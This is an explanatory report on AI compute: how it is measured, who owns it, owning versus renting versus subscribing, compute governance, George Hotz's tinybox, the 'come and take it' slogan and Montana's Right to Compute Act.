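# Public access to AI compute and the dispute over controlling it centrally

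## AI compute, who owns it and what access to it means

AI compute is the specialised hardware used to build and run artificial intelligence. The term also means the amount of calculation that hardware performs, as in "this model took a lot of compute to build". A few American technology companies own most of the hardware. Some people want individuals, small firms and universities to have much more of it. Others think governments should know where the most powerful chips are and limit what their owners may do with them. These aims can conflict, because chips are harder to monitor when they have many owners.

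### What the hardware does and how to count it

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, a computer turns the question into numbers and combines them with the weights through billions of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. An ordinary computer's central processor handles a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a great many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires a small calculation for every dot on the screen. As the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, explains in a 2023 primer, the same design happens to suit AI. Chips such as Nvidia's H100, which their makers sell mainly for AI work in data centres, are closely related to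 the graphics cards in gaming computers, and this makes the subject of this report much more complicated.

AI compute is used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model. To train a language model, for example, a computer guesses the next word in a passage, compares its guess with the real word, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve later guesses, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, which leaves the parameters unchanged. One training run takes far more calculation than one answer, but a popular model gives a very large number of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already used most AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half its compute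 in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

A person can run a model with a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it, provided the developer has released its parameters for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Many frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are not open-weight.

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that no publicly known model had taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. By December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Our World in Data estimated that training compute for notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including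 many of the newest leading ones, so GPT-6 Astra may not have used the most compute.

Existing estimates vary considerably in quality. When a developer has not published how much compute it used to train a model, researchers estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from how many chips ran and for how long. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* puts the margin of error at a factor of three either way for the best-documented models and about thirty for the most speculative estimates.

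FLOP measure work done, but describing how much hardware someone has requires a measure of speed. Chips differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, a recent chip, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Researchers use the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the measure as an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and chips in use often fall short of them. A laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

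### Who owns the chips

Companies that run data centres on the largest scale are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks chips and models, estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, held perhaps another 3%. The remaining fifth or so belonged to smaller cloud companies, other businesses, governments and universities.

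The 71% is an estimate, because no public register of AI chips exists. Epoch AI used chipmakers' revenue and chip prices to work out roughly how many chips were sold, then divided them among buyers. Nvidia, which made most of the world's AI compute, told investors for much of 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts had published estimates for individual customers, with Microsoft the largest. Epoch AI compared these with each company's spending on buildings and equipment, and adjusted the estimates that did not fit. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from about 11% to about 13%, for example, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of a fast-growing budget on Nvidia chips. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves were counted as theirs. Finally, Epoch AI ran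 the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs at random, and took the middle result.

The method is too imprecise for a difference of a few percentage points to matter, and Epoch AI's own newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds. The estimate's omissions matter more for the argument about private ownership. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it counts Nvidia's flagship AI GPUs but not its gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI. The 71% is therefore a share of data-centre chips and excludes the graphics cards in people's homes. Including those cards would lower the five companies' share by an unknown amount.

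The figures are also a year old, and the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that pace held through 2026, most of the AI compute now in existence is newer than the count. The hyperscalers' share may also have fallen. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of Google's chips for itself.

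Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both owned very little of that. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them. Google rents out or uses elsewhere a large part of what it owns, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had less to work with than OpenAI. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) is that the five developers with the most compute together used under half of the world's supply. The rest goes to uses such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see, generating images, and running open-weight models.

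### Owning, renting and using

"Access to AI" can mean owning the hardware, renting it by the hour from a cloud company, or using a finished model that somebody else runs. These arrangements differ in what the user gets and who can take it away.

A four-doctor clinic might want software that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. This requires only inference, because the clinic doesn't want to train a model.

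The clinic could buy a computer with a good GPU, download an open-weight model and run it on site. The recordings would never leave the building, the software would work without the internet, and no supplier could change how it behaves. The model's developer may stop publishing new versions but has no practical way to recall the clinic's copy. The drawbacks are that the model has to fit on the clinic's machine and somebody has to maintain that machine. The clinic would lose this access only if the computer broke down or was stolen, if the clinic defaulted on the loan that paid for it, or if a government banned or seized it. Sastry and colleagues also discuss enforcing rules through hardware that an authority could restrict remotely. They have data-centre chips in mind, but anyone who owned a chip built that way would have less secure access to it, closer to that of someone renting.

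The clinic could instead rent chips from a cloud company. It could then use far better chips than it could afford to buy, for only as many hours as it needs, and still choose its own open-weight model and adapt it to the doctors' way of writing. But the recordings would pass through the cloud company's data centre, and that company can end the contract, raise the price or give priority to larger customers, even if it has no ill will towards clinics. AI Now's primer mentions reports from 2023 that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, most likely because of heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI.

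The clinic's simplest option is to subscribe to a note-taking service built on a model such as Claude or GPT. The clinic then needs no special hardware or technical staff, and it probably gets the best notes. If the developer of a frontier model keeps the parameters secret, the clinic can use that model only through a service, even if it owns enough H100s to run it. But subscribing makes the clinic dependent on several companies. The firm that sells the note-taking service can close, the developer can retire the model or change what it will and will not do, and the cloud company that hosts them can cut off either one.

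Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, makes this point against Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, whose manifesto promised to put very powerful AI in everybody's hands. Goodman argues that every personal agent and business tool in the manifesto would still depend on the few companies that own the compute and decide how to allocate it. The objection is sound for hosted models. It is weaker for someone who runs an open-weight model at home, though that person still had to buy a chip and rely on a developer with a great deal of compute to train the model.

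Large AI developers also rent compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A company of that size can negotiate a long contract and use several suppliers, while a small customer such as a clinic will mostly have to accept the standard terms.

### Being free to have compute and being given it

"Right to compute" laws protect people against government limits on owning or using computing hardware and software. Philosophers call a right not to be stopped a negative right and a claim to be given something a positive right, and much of the confusion in arguments about compute comes from treating the two as the same. Right-to-compute laws protect a negative right, so they do not help a clinic that cannot afford a computer. A voucher would help, but someone has to pay for it. A person can fully support a right-to-compute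 law and still think that taxpayers have no obligation to provide anyone with a GPU.

The positive claim usually takes the form of public compute, which Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, define loosely as using government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. A government can hand out hardware, pay for time on a commercial cloud, or open up a supercomputer it runs. The clinic would own its compute only if it were given hardware. If the government paid for cloud time, the clinic would be renting, and it could lose access through a budget cut as well as through a decision by the cloud company. It might not qualify for any of this support, since Davies and Vipra found that most existing schemes primarily serve researchers.

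Neither a right against the government nor a subsidy would stop a cloud company from turning the clinic away. Goodman proposes a further option that fits neither description well. It borrows from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities, under which a company may have to serve all customers on equal terms. The clinic would still pay its own bill, but the owners of the data centres would lose some of their freedom to choose whom they serve. A strict defender of private property might well count that as interference.

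There are three positions on these questions. Supporters of private ownership believe people and firms should be able to own AI hardware and run what they like on it without asking permission. Supporters of public provision believe governments should pay for compute and open it to those the market leaves out. Supporters of central control, through an approach called compute governance, believe powerful AI can be kept safe only if governments know where large numbers of AI chips are and can limit their use.

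One person can hold some version of all three views. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, come fairly close. They argue that chips are a good means of governing AI because officials can count and withhold physical chips, whereas data and finished models are easy to copy. They also see good reasons to support wider use of AI compute by universities, civil society and governments, and the first safeguard they recommend is to exempt small-scale computing from control altogether. Under such rules, a government could register the largest data centres, pay for a university's cloud time and leave the computer in the clinic's back room unregulated.

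Such a compromise depends on small machines staying fairly harmless. Sastry and colleagues say one limit of their approach is that some narrow models have dangerous capabilities but need little compute. They also observe that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for uses that export controls on data-centre chips were meant to prevent.

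## The case for private ownership and the slogan "come and take it"

Some supporters of private ownership would reject even a rule that covered only the largest data centres, because they don't expect a government to stop there. Some of them answer any proposed restriction with "come and take it", a slogan from 1835, when Texan settlers in Gonzales refused to return a cannon to Mexican troops.

### From Gonzales to the graphics card

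In 1831 the Mexican government lent a small cannon to the settlers of Gonzales, in Mexican Texas, for defence against Comanche raids. By September 1835 the settlers and the central government were close to war, and the army sent about a hundred soldiers to retrieve the cannon. The settlers refused, and volunteers arrived from nearby settlements. On 2 October they attacked the soldiers' camp under a homemade flag with a picture of the cannon and the words "Come and take it". The soldiers withdrew without the cannon, and Texans remember the skirmish as the first of the Texas Revolution. Plutarch attributes a similar reply, made many centuries earlier, to the Spartan king Leonidas when the Persians told his men to hand over their weapons.

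American gun owners put both versions on flags and stickers, often with a modern rifle where the Gonzales flag had its cannon. The owners mean that they would not obey an order to surrender their guns, so the government would have to send people house to house, at some risk, to collect them.

By November 2023, people were using the slogan about AI. A few hours after OpenAI's first developer conference, hundreds of people went to a party called "Keep AI Open" in a San Francisco nightclub. The journalist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, described a sign there that paired the motto "Come and Take It" with a diagram of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023) dates the party to 6 November. The musician Grimes told the crowd from the DJ booth that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI.

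People now use the slogan about GPUs too, though it is unknown who did so first. A GPU is easier to confiscate than a neural network because it is a single physical object, like the cannon, while anyone who has a neural network's file can copy it before the police seize it.

The slogan reflects a theory that whoever has the most of something dangerous will behave better if many other people have some too. None of them has to be able to win a fight alone, as long as overcoming all of them would be slow and difficult. The gun-rights group Open Source Defense applies this theory to AI in *OSD 384*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026. The group wrote that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, rests on the idea that "dangerous technology should be decentralized" and that the good effects will take care of the bad ones. It wants to spread AI more widely because AI is dangerous.

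### The argument for owning the hardware

The website Right to Compute bases its case on freedom of thought: "Compute is to thought as the printing press was to speech." A right to speak would be worth little if it excluded printing and the telephone, and by the same reasoning a right to think should cover the machines that people think with. The site's historical example is the Soviet Union, which tightly controlled copying machines because it feared what people would publish. The argument also appeals to property rights, holding that someone who has paid for a graphics card and harms nobody with it shouldn't need permission to use it. Montana has a statute that combines the property and expression arguments.

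The comparison with the press works well when a person uses a model to read, write and reason, but less well when the software can act. A model that moves money or breaks into other computers does more than help its owner think, and courts have never treated everything a person does with a machine as speech. So even if a right to think with a computer protects the clinic's note-taking software, it may not protect an agent that can attack a hospital.

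The risk of losing rented access became a much stronger argument for ownership in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. The podcast ChinaTalk traced the shutdown to a government letter received less than a day before the model went offline. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* says the government had barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Open access returned after twenty days. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says Anthropic had by then promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in a newsletter from the same month, blames both the company and the government for restricting what others could do with frontier models. It says businesses and whole countries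 were now hurrying to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

But Anthropic had never released Fable's parameters, so people with good computers at home lost access to it along with everyone else. They could only keep using open-weight models.

Suppliers can also watch what their customers do. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities before the company's leaders decided against it. Someone who wants a private machine will be troubled that employees could read the conversations at all, while many other people will be more troubled that OpenAI did not call the police. If the killer had used a model running at home, the conversations would have stayed private, but no one would have seen anything to report.

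Advocates add that a person without AI will be at the mercy of people who have it. Right to Compute accuses large AI companies, safety activists and governments of a shared paternalism, in which they would limit powerful AI to a trusted circle to protect everyone else. The campaigners expect any such circle to abuse its advantage, and they believe citizens with their own AI could look after themselves.

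The worry about being defenceless supports private hardware only in combination with the worry that a supplier might withdraw access. If a landlord has software that can draft a lawsuit in a minute, a tenant who has to answer it alone needs good AI, but it makes little difference who owns the chip. A subscription might serve the tenant better than a weaker model at home, unless the supplier cuts the tenant off or sides with the landlord. The argument also assumes that AI helps defenders about as much as attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of concentrated power but would speed up defensive technologies in particular.

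Finally, advocates expect governments that have built the means to control compute to expand that control. Right to Compute's main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training any model, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for training a model mainly on biological sequences, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster of computers. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. These figures are far beyond any home computer, but the campaigners call the thresholds "only the beginning" and object that officials can lower them without a legislative vote.

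President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended this particular control. A year later his administration introduced its own rules on AI chips. According to Alexander, they require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and to send chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. The action against Fable followed. Government control over AI did grow, under a president whom opponents of regulation had welcomed, but none of these measures applied to people's own computers.

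Alexander was defending Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 for a US-China agreement to track AI chips and slow AI development. He compares its chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies and leave most other people alone. He also concedes that banning cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches. Xanax comes from a small number of registered factories, whereas the cocaine ban required the police to look for the drug among the public. A rule for the few companies that make and buy data-centre chips would resemble the controls on Xanax. Owners have good reason to dread a rule against graphics cards that millions of people already have, because it would resemble the cocaine ban.

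Plan A contains no such ban, but it could still affect consumer hardware. If production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice its current level, possible responses under the plan would be a cap with tradable permits or a redesign that made consumer chips unable to train AI. Alexander expects little harm from this, but the passage alarmed one reader who replied to him on Astral Codex Ten. That reader runs a powerful workstation built from old server parts and isn't worried about laptops and phones, but fears having to register the workstation or buy a chip that restricts what its owner can calculate. The reader would accept a law only if it did not touch anything that can run from a normal household socket.

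Another reader explained how a narrow rule might expand even if its drafters were sincere. Suppose the law covers every chip above some level of performance. Chipmakers will then design a chip that falls just below it, and that chip becomes the cheapest legal way to train AI. Regulators must lower the limit to keep the rule effective, and after doing this a few times they will be tempted to set it very low. Other readers replied that AI chips are specialised enough to tell apart from gaming cards, and that laws set arbitrary limits all the time. American food inspectors accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, because chipmakers would profit from getting as close to the limit as possible and apple butter makers don't.

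### George Hotz and the price of a petaflop

George Hotz has tried to win this argument by selling computers. He was the first person to unlock an iPhone, broke into Sony's PlayStation 3 so that it would run any program, and founded Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. Hotz fears that only a small group will have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, while many others who worry about superintelligence fear that it will escape human control.

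In an interview for Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, Hotz said he decided to start his company, tiny corp, after seeing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testify before Congress. He wondered how likely the government was to nationalise Nvidia or "clamp down on accessibility of [machine learning] compute". He wanted to make sure this "can't happen structurally", so he sought a market with so many sellers and owners that a clampdown would be impractical even if politicians changed the law.

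A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Commoditising it means making it like wheat or petrol, which buyers choose mostly by price and hardly at all by supplier. Hotz thought software was the main obstacle. At the time of the interview, a $999 graphics card from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, could do 123 trillion operations per second, and he considered it the best value on the market. Almost nobody used it for AI, because Nvidia's cards came with much better programming tools. Tiny corp therefore wrote tinygrad, a program that breaks any AI model down into about 25 basic operations, compared with about 250 in similar software. Developers then have far fewer operations to make fast on a new chip, and customers can change chipmakers without starting again.

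The company's computer, the tinybox, was to cost $15,000. Its specifications match those of six of the AMD cards: 738 trillion operations per second and 144 gigabytes of memory. The memory could hold the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The machine drew 1,600 watts from a single American household socket, so it would just pass the workstation owner's test. Its speed was a little under a petaflop, so the price works out at about $20,000 per petaflop.

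Hotz judges how far there is to go in units of 20 petaflops, which he calls "a person of compute". When the interview appeared, one unit required 64 Nvidia A100 chips, which cost $640,000 to $1 million, not including the rest of the computer. Twenty-seven tinyboxes would have provided the same compute for about $405,000, a real saving but still the price of a house.

Building the machine also showed how much an independent computer maker depends on its suppliers. T0@st reported in *Tiny Corp. Pauses Development of AMD Radeon GPU-based Tinybox AI Cluster* that the AMD cards' firmware, the low-level software built into them, did not work properly in the tinybox. Hotz had estimated a 70% chance that AMD would publish parts of the code. When AMD did not do so in time, tiny corp paused the project and looked at hardware from Intel and from Nvidia, whose hold on the market it was founded to reduce.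 At the end of 2025, tiny corp's computer sales came to about $2 million a year, which would be roughly 130 machines at $15,000 each.

In January 2026 Hotz published a post titled *Will I ever own a zettaflop?* A zettaflop is a million petaflops. He imagined having the equivalent of a million Claudes, or "50,000 people working for you, all aligned with you, all answering as one". He gets 50,000 by dividing a zettaflop by his person of compute. At the precision Hotz uses for the tinybox, a zettaflop would take around a million H100s today, nearly as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

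Readers discussed the post on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that surprisetalk (2026) opened that April. One considered what might happen if a zettaflop cost $30 million. Alexander puts the price of one H100 at $40,000, so the chips alone would now cost about $40 billion. He estimates that the price of computation falls by 30% a year, and at that rate the chips would take about twenty years to fall to $30 million. Another reader calculated that ten megawatts for each of eight billion people is about half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Several readers disliked the motive, and one complained that people like Hotz would compete for resources with those who need only a little compute.

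The energy calculation somewhat weakens the post's picture of dispersed power. Even if everyone can perhaps have a tinybox one day, this planet can't supply a zettaflop for each person, so the first people to own one would have an enormous advantage over their neighbours. Hotz's case for cheap, widely sold hardware still holds, but his wish for a million Claudes of his own has much more in common with what the large laboratories are already doing.

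### Allies with different aims

The party in San Francisco belonged to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and without guardrails. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's introduction to a May 2022 tweet from an account called Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs Extropic, an AI hardware start-up. Accelerationists oppose regulation and would rather see AI software published than left with large corporations, so they usually side with the owners of home computers on practical questions.

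Their reasons are different. Roose reports that the founders write in their manifesto of bringing about the "next evolution of consciousness" and creating new forms of life. Someone who wants a GPU as protection against a superintelligence therefore has allies who would welcome one. Hotz worries about who will have superintelligence, whereas an accelerationist could be content with one company winning the race, provided that nobody slowed it down.

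Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, named Beff Jezos among the patron saints of his own manifesto in October 2023. *The Right to Bear Technology*, by the firm's Katherine Boyle (2025), argues that of the 27 constitutional amendments, only the Second explicitly gives Americans a right to a specific piece of technology. Boyle concludes that the technology industry owes more to that amendment than to the First, because technology is a kind of force and force protects every other right. Her claim that only the Second names a technology is debatable, since the First protects "the press", a term that can also refer to the printing press. Boyle expects the objection from her colleagues in San Francisco and tells them to remember their "rightful place".

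Most of Boyle's essay is about national strength. In 1960 the weapons maker Lockheed employed six times as many people in Sunnyvale as Hewlett-Packard did, and in 1965 the Defense Department bought 72% of all integrated circuits. Boyle sees this as a proud history that the industry should resume, but a close partnership between the government and the chip industry is more or less what Hotz fears. Boyle says technology is for everyone who wants to use it, but she doesn't argue for GPUs at home. Her right to technology, like the future in Mark Zuckerberg's manifesto, could coexist with a few companies owning nearly all the chips.

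*We Must Seize the Means of Compute*, a December 2025 essay on a political candidate's campaign website, has the most radical title of the group but possibly the most modest demand. One reader on frontpage, a site that republishes Hacker News, quoted its claim that the hardware "is already here". On this view, gaming computers and laptops can run AI well enough if programmers write more efficient software. Another reader took the essay to be proposing degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy, which would make it the opposite of e/acc and far from Hotz's million Claudes. The proposal is attractive because people could act on it without new laws or much money.

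Most of these advocates stand to gain if they persuade people. Hotz sells computers, Verdon's company develops AI hardware, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Open Source Defense makes small investments in firms that it thinks increase decentralisation. These interests don't show that the advocates are wrong, and the large developers have interests too. Right to Compute accuses them of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors. The advocates' interests help explain where they differ. A firm that invests in AI companies gains from a rule against government interference whether customers own or rent their chips, while Hotz's company benefits only if people want to own them.

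### Guns, personal computers and encryption

The comparison with guns is most convincing on the difficulty of enforcement. Shooting News Weekly's *How to Preserve Gun Rights* (2024) includes a passage in which Open Source Defense calls guns "the original e/acc". Its examples include 3D-printed guns, which went from a proof of concept to fairly practical weapons, and parts designed to comply with assault weapon bans. In each case, people found new designs faster than legislators could regulate the old ones. Governments that tried to restrict home AI hardware could expect the same problem, especially since gaming cards have many innocent uses.

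The comparison with guns is much weaker on the balance of power. A civilian's rifle is not very different from a soldier's, and nobody can fire a thousand rifles at once, so a large number of gun owners is a serious obstacle to a small army. A company, however, can run all its chips together. An original tinybox does about three-quarters of the arithmetic of one H100, and Google has the equivalent of about five million H100s. To match Google, private owners would need between six and seven million tinyboxes, costing about $100 billion, and would then have to make them work together over home internet connections. Widely held hardware could still be useful for exposing wrongdoing or for keeping a business alive when a supplier cuts it off, but this resilience falls short of the deterrence implied by "come and take it".

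American law does not protect every weapon. When the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own guns in 2008, it accepted the tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual weapons", and federal law forbids civilians to own machine guns made since 1986. If AI hardware counts as arms, somebody has to decide whether it is more like a hunting rifle or a machine gun. One reader of the *Seize* essay compared open AI to nuclear weapons. That reader normally favours open-source software, but argued that if everyone has technology that can help design a deadly virus, someone will almost certainly misuse it. Campaigners invite this objection when they describe computers as weapons, and could mostly avoid it by comparing them to printing presses.

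Personal computers are a more favorable precedent. In the early 1970s, companies, universities and governments owned almost all computers. Hobbyists began buying kits such as the Altair 8800 in 1975, and within about ten years millions of small computers in homes and offices were doing jobs that the owners of the big machines had never planned for. Some readers on frontpage expect AI to go the same way as chips get cheaper and software improves. The history of personal computers supports them on price. It also supports doubting anyone who claims to know in advance that ordinary people have no use for a powerful machine.

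One of those readers agreed but worried that somebody will always have a bigger machine than yours, with a smarter AI on it. This didn't matter much in 1980. A shopkeeper's spreadsheet was just as useful whether or not a bank had a mainframe, because the shopkeeper wasn't using it to resist the bank. The case for AI as self-defence depends on relative strength, and cheaper chips help the largest buyers too. Early computer owners could also write their own programs, while someone who runs an open-weight model at home relies on a developer with a data centre to make the next one. Nor did the personal computer prevent concentration, since the hyperscalers grew when nearly every customer already had a computer.

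The 1990s fight over encryption came closest of the three to a victory for the advocates. At the time, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption under the same rules as weapons. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions. Officials had warned that strong encryption would help criminals and terrorists, and it did help some of them, but it also made online shopping and banking possible.

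A reader of Open Source Defense's newsletter thought encryption's supporters had won more because nobody could stop it than because of any legal argument. If so, the precedent favours open-weight models far more than GPUs, because people can copy the models as easily as they copied PGP. Advanced chips are made by a few companies in factories that take years to build, and a government that wanted to limit the supply could start with those manufacturers.

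Encryption also gives the weak an advantage that AI may not. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a message so well that an intelligence agency with the world's largest computers can't read it. Nobody has shown that AI gives defenders a similar advantage. With such an advantage, a tinybox could protect its owner from Google, and the advocates' argument would be nearly complete. But in a contest between two AI systems doing similar work, more compute usually helps.

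The history of restrictions built into hardware is more encouraging for people like the workstation owner. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each key. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access to the key. Few people bought phones that contained the chip, and the project was over by 1996. But the Clipper chip was voluntary, so customers could choose another phone. If a rule bound every maker of consumer chips, customers' only alternative would be the hardware they already had.

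## Right-to-compute laws in American states

Some advocates want laws in place before a government proposes limits on home computers, so that any such limit would have to pass a difficult test in court. Montana enacted the first general law of this kind in April 2025. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored it. The bill originated at the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

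### Montana's act, clause by clause

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is about four pages long. In its preamble, the legislature complains of "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing, but also acknowledges that technology leaders think some uses of powerful computers may seriously endanger public health and safety.

In the findings, the legislature declares that Montana's constitutional protections for property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. Montana's courts may give this interpretation some weight, but they don't have to accept it because they decide for themselves what the constitution means.

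The central clause allows state and local governments to restrict people's ownership or use of computational resources "for lawful purposes" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". It also describes such restrictions as infringing the rights to property and free expression. A judge could read that description as a comment on all restrictions or as something the challenger has to prove first. The word "lawful" also makes the protection uncertain, because legislators can make a use unlawful by banning it.

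The legal definition of computational resources covers any tool or system, digital or analog, that helps people compute, store, send or use information. This includes a graphics card, a cloud service, a data centre with 300,000 chips and probably a photocopier. The definition has no size limit, so a hyperscaler has the same protection as a household.

The act binds the state, its counties, its towns and all their departments. It applies to their laws, permits, conditions, tests and administrative practices, but not to anything a private company does.

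A compelling interest must be "of the highest order", and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act gives four examples of compelling interests: making sure operators of AI-controlled infrastructure have a risk policy, stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data-centre buildings. A court may recognise others.

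Montana's act imposes only one duty on people who use AI. If an AI system wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure, its operator must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counts 22 kinds of facility that qualify as critical infrastructure, including power plants and water systems. The operator may write the policy after the system is running, and the act sets no penalty for not writing one. The duty also applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define.

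The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, but several later accounts describe it as law, including the Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute moves forward in other states* (2026) and Zhukova's *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (2025).

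Montana's act ends with a clause stating that no part of it should be read to override federal law. The state couldn't have done that anyway, since the US Constitution places valid federal law above state law.

### What the government would have to prove

Someone who challenges an ordinary business regulation under the US Constitution usually has to show that it has no rational connection to any legitimate purpose, and nearly always loses. Montana's test is much closer to strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to show that its aim is vital, that the restriction is needed to achieve it, and that the rule doesn't affect more people or machines than necessary. If the evidence is inconclusive, the government loses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that innovators "are innocent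 until proven guilty" under such a law.

In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) testified in support of a similar bill, saying that government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". This overstates what either text does, because neither requires a court to approve rules in advance. A rule would apply until somebody sued and a judge blocked it.

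Suppose a Montana agency required anyone who keeps an AI server above a certain speed at home to register their name, address and machine, and a tinybox owner in Billings refused and sued.

The agency would probably first argue that registration doesn't restrict anything, because the owner can still run whatever they like. But the government actions the act covers include permits and conditions. If running an unregistered server carried a fine, the owner would have the better argument.

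The agency would then say it wants to stop people using home AI to attack hospitals or design viruses. Neither aim is among the act's four examples of a compelling interest, but a judge would very likely accept that saving lives is one. Proving that registration is necessary would be much harder. The agency would need evidence that machines of this size can do such harm and that a list of addresses would help prevent it. The owner would reply that attackers won't register, that hacking is already a crime, and that police can already get a warrant. A rule covering every gaming computer would almost certainly fail, but one with a high threshold and a confidential register might survive if the agency could show a record of real attacks from such machines.

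The owner would be in a weaker position if the legislature had passed the registration rule. One legislature can't bind the next with an ordinary statute, so legislators could repeal the 2025 act or specify that the new rule applies despite it. The owner would then have to persuade a court that the Montana constitution itself protects the server. The act is therefore most useful against counties, towns and state agencies.

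The act would not help the owner against a federal registration rule. The owner could argue that Congress never gave the agency this power, or that the rule violates the First or Fourth Amendment. The owner would have difficulty arguing that Congress has no power to regulate a computer at home, because in 2005 the Supreme Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

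State right-to-compute laws cannot block federal controls. This is a serious limitation because the controls that advocates fear most, such as limits on AI chips, would probably be federal. Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative in New Hampshire, told Pluribus News that President Biden's 2023 order was a large part of the reason for drafting a right-to-compute amendment there. No state law or constitution could have stopped that order, and Montana's act did not help people who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

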